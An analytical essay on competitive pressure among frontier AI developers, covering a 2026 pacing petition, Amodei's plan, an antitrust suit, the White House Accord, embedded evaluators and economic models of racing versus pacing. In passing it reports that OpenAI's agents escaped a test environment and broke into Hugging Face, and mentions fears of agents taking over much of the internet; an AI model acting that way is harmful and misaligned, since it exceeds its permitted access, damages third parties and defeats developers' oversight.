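The tendency to match a rival is the finding most likely to apply to companies. Fernández Domingos and Han note that copying strategies are also common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the result doesn't depend on this one game. Some safety policies similarly have clauses that let developers match a careless rival.

But after every round, the players saw exactly what their rivals had chosen. A developer often has to guess how carefully a competitor tested a model, so it might mistake a careful competitor for a careless one and respond accordingly, or fail to notice real carelessness.

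In the experiment, a player who chose Unsafe bore the whole expected loss from a setback, yet people still chose it more than half the time. Companies that pass some of the loss to outsiders have even more reason to take risks. Second place was also safe in the experiment, which is why Conditionally Safe did so well in the model when risk was high. But staying just behind the leader would not protect a company from a disaster that hit the whole industry.

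The stakes were also tiny. The prize was worth £2, and players who suffered a setback still kept their fixed £2 payment for taking part. Someone might gamble with that prize for fun but be far more careful with a company. Larger stakes could also make people take more risks, because a company that falls behind can lose its investors and staff. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

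The players also could not talk or make an agreement, which companies can do within the limits of antitrust law. Discussion more than tripled what groups earned in Ostrom and colleagues' experiment, so the rate of Unsafe choices in the AI race is closer to a test of what developers do without negotiating, and a poor forecast of what they would do after negotiating.

The threshold experiments suggest that talk might not be enough. Developers don't know what pace would be dangerous. If they agreed on a limit, a company that went slightly over it would add little to the risk and keep all of the commercial gain, much like a player who withheld one expensive chip. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups also set targets, and all of them failed once the range of possible thresholds was 20 chips or more. Penalties could make small breaches unprofitable, but only if the companies could detect them.

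## The 2026 attempt to agree on a slower pace

In Ostrom's experiments, players who could talk to each other earned far more than those who could not, even when their promises were not binding. In the summer of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began talking publicly about pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### The July statement

A petition called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier developers. The petition warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government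 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but its description would fit an assurance game equally well. In an assurance game, each lab prefers to slow down if the others do. The tools for coordinating a slowdown would then only have to show labs reliably that their rivals were holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also have to penalize labs that didn't.

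People signed for different reasons, so the signatures don't show which game the developers are playing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, while xAI was conspicuously missing.

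Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI added that the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future". The endorsements required very little of them, since both companies remained free to train at full speed.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk.

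| Step | Who would have to act | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company by itself | Outsiders learn whether the company keeps its promises |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies, with government support | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Similar limits for developers elsewhere |

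Anthropic committed only to the first step, which places outside reviewers inside a company with roughly an employee's access. This step does not slow any developer down, but it could make a later agreement believable.

In the assurance game in the first section, a firm should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above two thirds. Suppose it puts that chance at 60 percent. If an evaluator at the rival would report 80 percent of breaches and never reports a false one, a clean report raises the estimate to 88 percent, and the firm holds back. If the rival can suppress findings so that only 20 percent of breaches are reported, a clean report raises the estimate only to 65 percent, and the firm skips its tests. The evaluator's right to publish therefore matters as much as its access.

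The second step would be a quota. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint where a model that can break into software by itself would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer could continue work on it. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI. He expected some of these measures to require government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

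### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

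Musk's version, which would limit only public releases, would leave much of the hazard in place. It would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test. Holland & Knight reports that about 95 percent of them ran on a research model. Rivals would also have little reason to slow down if they knew a company was still improving its models in private.

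President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as calling the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The companies therefore could not count on the government support that Amodei's second step required.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and replies of 12 September, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

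The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety, but they object to competitors arranging a slowdown among themselves, which they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US law generally protects such requests even when the requested rules would restrict competition, so the July petition seems fairly safe.

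Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only to agreements. Companies may hold the same opinion, and may even slow down at the same time, if each decides for itself. The plaintiffs must therefore show that the September exchange committed the companies to something, which may be difficult. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither he nor Musk endorsed all of Amodei's plan, and that Musk named no specific policy. The companies' best defence is that they agreed to nothing, which is also a good reason to doubt that the exchange slowed anyone down.

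It is unclear how far the case has progressed since September.

### Why a slower pace looks like a cut in output

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. When rivals agree to produce less, customers pay more or get less for their money. An agreement to improve models more slowly is similar in form, because subscribers pay largely for what the model can do.

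Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. According to Holland & Knight, a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was harmful.

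Even the rule of reason may leave out most of the benefit of pacing. Suppose an agreement delays a better model by six months, and the improvement would have been worth $2 a month to each of 50 million subscribers. Together they lose $600 million. If the delay lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves an expected $1 billion, but mostly for people who don't subscribe. The agreement is worthwhile for society, but a court that looks only at competition for subscriptions could strike it down.

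Successful antitrust plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses, or $1.8 billion in this example. The lawsuit may therefore have changed incentives more than the statements that provoked it did, by making an explicit agreement look more expensive.

### What rivals may tell one another

Sharing safety information carries less antitrust risk. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and differs from what a cartel needs, such as future prices, output or business plans.

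By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably explain to its rivals how its agents escaped from their test environment. Each company could then repair its own systems and still choose its own release dates. Telling rivals when the next model will be ready, or how much computing power it will use, is closer to the kind of disclosure that the agencies distinguished from sharing threat information. Test results for an unreleased model fall in between, because they reveal both a danger and the company's competitive position. In some of the racing models, information about competitive position also makes a close race more dangerous.

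The 2014 statement was about cyber threats, and its reasoning doesn't extend to an agreement on pace. The two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so companies have less guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing.

Holland & Knight finds that existing statutes offer only partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. A shared safety laboratory could qualify, but the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere.

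Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Informal approval would not be enough, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved their scheme. Full protection from private lawsuits would need a statutory basis. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence. That is true of evaluators and safety research, but a joint limit on speed would probably need an exemption.

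### Who gains from a slower pace

The cartel objection has force because the companies could profit from slowing down even if AI were perfectly safe. In the spending contest described earlier, the four firms more than double their expected profits if they all halve their spending. The companies' enthusiasm for pacing is therefore weak evidence that pacing is necessary.

Amodei answers that outsiders would check how the companies used the time. But a cartel can also use inspectors, to catch members who exceed their quotas. A better test is whether a company can end the restriction by making its product safe. That would clear a safety checkpoint but would not lift a quota on output.

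In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Whether pacing protects established companies depends on its design. If a rule halves everyone's speed, a company eight months behind the leader needs sixteen months to reach the leader's present position. But the follower can catch up if the rule holds the leader at a checkpoint until it passes safety tests.

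Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. *China Daily* called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei gave them grounds for this view. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that it can't overtake American companies while they slow down. The restrictions would give American companies more time, but a Chinese developer has little reason to join a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

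Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a further difficulty because developers cannot recall a model they have published, even under an agreement. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on such models, but it wants to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. If the leading developers slowed down, those that depend on distillation would also slow somewhat because they would have less to copy, but those that can make their own advances would not.

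The plaintiffs' remaining argument is that each company could slow down by itself. This is partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work over the summer, and in the toy model of a race, a small public commitment to caution leaves a firm slightly better off. But a large commitment leaves the firm worse off in that model, and companies that need investors may find even a moderate one difficult. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

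### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for advanced AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia took part. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems.
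2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, so it applies to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which a rule about releases would miss. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Each company also applies the controls to itself, which largely avoids the antitrust problem but leaves the competitive problem unsolved.

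Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A company can therefore satisfy it with an easy test and a friendly auditor, and rivals can't readily compare results. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, examined how all developers could stop when one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. The accord has no such trigger, so it doesn't require other companies to act when one fails an audit.

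The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards. It is unclear whether they have met or agreed on any. Their statement also says that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

The accord carries no legal penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The board committee is probably the part most likely to affect behaviour. Directors who have received a written warning would find it harder to claim after an accident that they did not know of the danger, so ignoring the warning becomes riskier for them whatever rival companies do. That effect depends on auditors finding the problems and being free to report them.

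### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei's first step has progressed furthest. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical risks |
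| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to level 2 | METR |

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. An evaluator that works for several developers could compare their practices, which would help in setting a common standard, but each developer would also have more reason to withhold information from it.

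Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. This helps rivals and the public interpret a report with no alarming findings, because METR could object if Anthropic had redacted too much.

Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, Mowshowitz wrote that it was good that the laboratories were letting evaluators in, but that they were not providing the full employee-like access they had promised.

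Even so, the arrangement changes Anthropic's incentives, because METR is now more likely to discover a broken promise and can tell the public. But METR can hold Anthropic only to promises the company has made, and Anthropic's safety policy doesn't require it to delay a model when it is in a close race with a careless rival.

### From agreement to legislation

In November Amodei turned to legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would restrict how fast companies advance, as his second step was meant to do. A legal limit would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not colluding. It would also bind developers that never volunteered.

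Amodei still sees some use in voluntary action in the meantime. He claims that good practices spread through competition for staff. He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take more interest in it. If he is right, some precautions benefit a company whether or not its rivals adopt them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Competition for staff also seems better suited to spreading visible practices, such as publishing research, than a delay that makes a company lose its lead.

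Mowshowitz supports the proposed audits and risk reports too, but he doubts that a law could specify a report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could not easily game. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless someone could act on a bad result.

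## Models of slowing down until safety catches up

In the autumn of 2026, economists published two models of when competing AI developers would slow down without a law forcing them to. Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University finished *Cooperating against Catastrophe* twelve days after Amodei's September essay. Li Gan of Texas A&M University followed in November with *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the simple racing model described earlier, a firm makes its own system safer by going slower, and in these two models the delay also gives safety research time to catch up.

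### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and can change it at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit to a firm's capability. Safety knowledge sets a threshold for safe capability, which rises by *g* units a year, a rate below 1 that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Once it rises above the threshold, a disaster can strike that permanently ends both firms' profits.

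Each firm's profit rises at rate *a* with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate *b* with its rival's. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b* per year.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g* and stay exactly on the threshold. Their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) and they face no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, each firm is worth this many times its current yearly profit:

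1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

If they race, their profits grow faster, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard of *h* a year lowers a firm's value just as a higher discount rate would:

1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*)

Pacing is worth more to both firms when

*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

The left side is the hazard that pacing avoids, and the right side is the profit growth it gives up. The discount rate cancels out. With *a* − *b* at 6 percent and *g* at 0.5, the cutoff is a hazard of 3 percent a year.

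| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| 1% | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| 3% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| 8% | 8.3 | 14.3 |

At a hazard of 2 percent, both firms prefer racing, although the chance of a disaster within ten years is 18 percent. They have no collective-action problem, because neither would want to slow down even if the other did the same. But the public bears a risk that the firms ignore. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms counted any of the public's losses.

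### When racing and pacing are both stable

Even if both firms would rather pace, each may keep racing because it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, above which racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If *a* is 10 percent and *b* is 4 percent, this cutoff is 5 percent.

| Hazard per year | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
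| Below 3% | yes | no |
| 3% to 5% | yes | yes |
| Above 5% | no | yes |

The cutoffs differ because the rival keeps racing in one case and slows down in the other. A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth and still loses *b* per year to the rival's progress. If both slow down, each also gains from the other's slower progress, so each gives up only (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* is 0.8, they fall to 1.2 and 2 percent.

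Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a paper on a similar race, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January that fits this description. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

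The September paper models a firm with a small lead that slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe for good. If the rival races on, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, having lost about 1.5 percent of its value by slowing down. This small loss is enough to make the leader race from the start if it expects the rival not to slow down.

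When the two firms are equally advanced, one firm slowing down alone doesn't reduce the risk, even temporarily. The hazard depends on the capability of whichever firm is more advanced, and the rival keeps advancing at full speed.

The firms can also stop too late. Suppose they are level with each other but already above the threshold, with a hazard of 4 percent. To become safe, they have to stop and wait, and the hazard continues while they do, because the models they have already built stay dangerous until safety catches up. With the numbers above, waiting is worthwhile if it takes no more than about two years. If safety is further behind, both firms do better to keep racing and accept the risk.

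For a hazard between the cutoffs, the firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up, much as in the repeated choice described in the first section. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, two firms that start level on the threshold can therefore sustain pacing whenever it is worth more to them than racing, provided each firm immediately sees what the other does.

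### Hidden capabilities

Developers usually finish a model months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which a firm's rival can't see the model. A firm that abandons the slow pace can race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

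Pacing survives if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, their formula gives the following limits.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 3.1% | 9 months |
| 3.5% | 4 years |
| 4% | 9 years |
| 4.5% | 18 years |
| 5% or more | any lag |

These lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, and the 4 years would become about 5 months.

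When the lag exceeds the limit, both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each gains by racing in secret, so secrecy turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Above the upper cutoff, secrecy makes no difference because secret racing is too dangerous even for the firm that does it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal progress. But in the models by Emery and colleagues, revealing capabilities could make a close race more dangerous. Firms in those models choose their precautions once, so they can use the information only to decide how hard to race. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, early information also lets a rival respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters breaches. However, an evaluator's reports would deter breaches only if rivals learned from them how capable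 a company's unreleased models were, which is what the company would most like to keep private.

The model also assumes that a hidden capability is not dangerous until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so this assumption is probably too optimistic.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice in time that it has stopped. But each firm would prefer to stop second, and faster detection means it loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. If a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is willing to stop at all, somewhat faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, though even faster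 detection restores it.

### Three firms and a prize

Gan models three firms during a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides once, for the whole period, what share of its compute to devote to capability research. It devotes 5 percent to safety research, and customers get the rest.

Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute spent on research doubles the pace. If a firm spends half its compute on research, the period lasts 18 months. With a share of *x*, it lasts *T* months, where

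2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

Halving the share delays the end by only about four months, to 22.1 months, because a slower firm reaches each later stage with more compute, which makes up for much of the cut.

Delay gives safety research time to accumulate, and a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay also adds risk, because the firms spend more months running dangerous models. In the baseline, delay lowers risk overall.

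A firm accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by enough. Arriving a month later costs the firm 0.25 percent of its expected value through discounting. It also costs 2.5 percent through lower odds of a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's value. Together that is 2.75 percent. Because the firm counts only its own third of any reduction in the hazard, the delay has to lower the industry's total hazard by three times as much, or 8.25 percent. (At low levels of risk, 1 percent of hazard is about one percentage point of probability.)

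If a common rule delays all three firms by a month, no firm's odds of winning the prize change, and the firms jointly count the whole hazard. They then accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent.

| What drives the firms | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the uncounted hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
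| The prize alone | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The uncounted hazard alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the best common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Neither, but with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is nearly a complete halt at the start. But by month 69 a firm's compute has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute the firm had at the start.

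Neither the contest for the prize nor the undercounting of hazard produces much of a race alone. A firm that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a benefit to accept any loss from delay, including loss of the prize. The share of the risk attributed to the prize therefore depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule. If each firm already counts all the hazard its own research adds, removing the contest eliminates only 27 more points. The average of the two figures is about 65 percent of the gap.

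If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent, and the part of the hazard that each firm ignores becomes the larger cause. The two causes call for different policies. Sharing the prize equally would remove the contest. Making each firm pay for its rivals' losses would make it consider the whole hazard, but no firm could pay for those losses after a catastrophe.

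### What one firm's restraint does to its rivals

Gan also works out what happens if one firm commits itself to a lower research share and the other two respond.

| Restrained firm's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
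| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a firm that almost stops reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from its own restraint. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the chance would fall from 75 to 61 percent, and their response lowers it only a little further, to 57 percent.

The rivals slow down because one competitor has practically dropped out. Each of the other two now expects to win half the time, so a month's head start adds about 2.3 percent to what it already expects, instead of 2.5. This response depends on the size of the prize. Rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up if the prize were smaller and by slowing down if it were larger. Gan's baseline is exactly in between, where a small cut has no effect on rivals.

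Restraint also lowers the payoff of the firm that shows it. The table below applies Gan's payoff formula to three firms that can choose only between racing at 50 percent and following the common rule's pace. Values are scaled so that each firm gets 100 when all three race.

| Other firms that race | This firm's value if it races | This firm's value if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 469 | 332 |
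| 1 | 193 | 113 |
| 2 | 100 | 71 |

Racing is better for each firm in every row, but all three would more than triple their value by holding back together, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's restraint can lead its rival to hold back completely or not at all. The difference from Gan's model comes mostly from timing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other, so one can reward the other's restraint or punish a breach. Gan's firms choose a research share once and cannot react later. Real developers change their plans all the time, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but they can see little of one another's internal work.

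The models also differ in where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, each firm adds its own hazard to the total, so a firm that slows down reduces the risk whatever its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard comes only from the more advanced firm, so if two firms are level, one that slows down reduces the risk only if its rival does too. Gan's assumption fits accidents inside a company, such as the Hugging Face breach, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a danger that appears when anyone first reaches a certain capability.

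### Why the Accord leaves speed unchanged

Because the White House Accord sets no limit on speed, it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. A firm keeps its chance of the prize and still counts only a third of the hazard, so it stops speeding up at the same point as before.

The Accord's audits could make development safer by getting companies to spend more on safety. Gan tests this by raising every firm's spending.

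| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research leaves less hazard for an extra month of waiting to remove, so the firms have less reason to wait. When 25 percent of their compute goes to safety research, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The firms also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement in productivity would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if they kept their pace, but the risk falls only to 66 percent because they don't.

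The result about the Accord follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that the Accord changes neither the prize nor the share of the hazard that a firm counts. If the reports to the board made directors more cautious, the firm would count more of the hazard and might slow down. Gan does not model how well the audits and board committees work, so this remains possible.

### Publishing every finding

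In Gan's model, open publication slows the race as much as a common rule does. If every firm immediately publishes its capability findings, all three work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, which ends the contest for the prize. Each firm's research also advances all three together, so it contributes equally to how soon they all arrive and to the hazard they share. Each firm therefore makes the same trade-off between the two as under a common rule, and total research falls to the same 0.06 percent.

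Gan's result requires firms to publish all their research immediately. A firm that delays publication gets a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the same findings. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover criminals who might misuse what the firms publish.

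Monitoring how much compute a firm spends on safety could help enforce a safety requirement. But unlike publishing capability findings, it would leave the firm's discoveries private, and firms would still compete for the prize.

### Assumed inputs

Gan's model assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent rather than deriving them. These figures, along with the three companies and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under strict safety rules, come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes them as judgments used for illustration. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The finding that the prize is a powerful incentive therefore partly reflects the assumed speed of the race.

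If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Each month at a given stage is then so dangerous that moving through it faster avoids a lot of risk, which makes delay less valuable. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of that range. With the baseline strength of contest and a 12-month period, the firms put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

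The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the uncounted hazard are then enough to push the firms past the assumed speed, even without a contest for a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but someone who shares the typical researcher's view could easily put the full-speed chance below 12 percent.

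The value of delay also depends on safety research working. If it produced no useful knowledge, waiting would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the firms down. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. Neither model allows for the possibility that researchers need more advanced AI systems to learn how to make them safe. This is partly why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

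### Entrants, foreign rivals and outsiders

Both models assume a fixed number of firms, but a successful slowdown would make the industry more profitable, which would attract new firms that had not agreed to it. In Gan's baseline, a fourth racing firm raises research to the 95 percent limit and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. A common rule would therefore also have to cover entrants.

Foreign developers pose the same problem sooner. Fudenberg and Koh think their two players could also represent the United States and China, but their model has no third developer outside the agreement. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cites an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. Under a national rule that delayed arrival by 51 months, the leading developers would lose their lead long before the delay ended.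 If the rule can add no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

Neither model includes effects on outsiders, so "best" means best for the firms. Under Gan's common rule, customers get 95 percent of the firms' compute instead of 45 percent, but they wait more than four years longer for the most capable models. Customers' interests would be a reason to go faster, and the public's losses from a catastrophe would be a reason to go slower.

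Finally, everyone in both models agrees on how dangerous AI is. Suppose instead that two of Fudenberg and Koh's firms are equally advanced, but one puts the hazard at 2 percent a year and the other at 20 percent. The first is below the 3 percent cutoff, so it races whatever its rival does. The second would much prefer that both slow down, but it races too, because if it slowed alone, its rival would keep advancing and the danger would stay the same.

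## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and the AI forum

Companies that disagree about a danger may come to agree after an accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public turned against nuclear power, including operators whose plants had run normally. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and discredited chemical makers around the world. Both industries then drew up rules for themselves. The nuclear operators backed theirs with inspections and insurance, while the chemical makers at first relied mostly on promises.

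### Inspectors from other plants

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that INPO has no legal authority over its members. INPO sets objectives above the legal minimum required by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lets each utility decide how to meet them, and relies on peer pressure.

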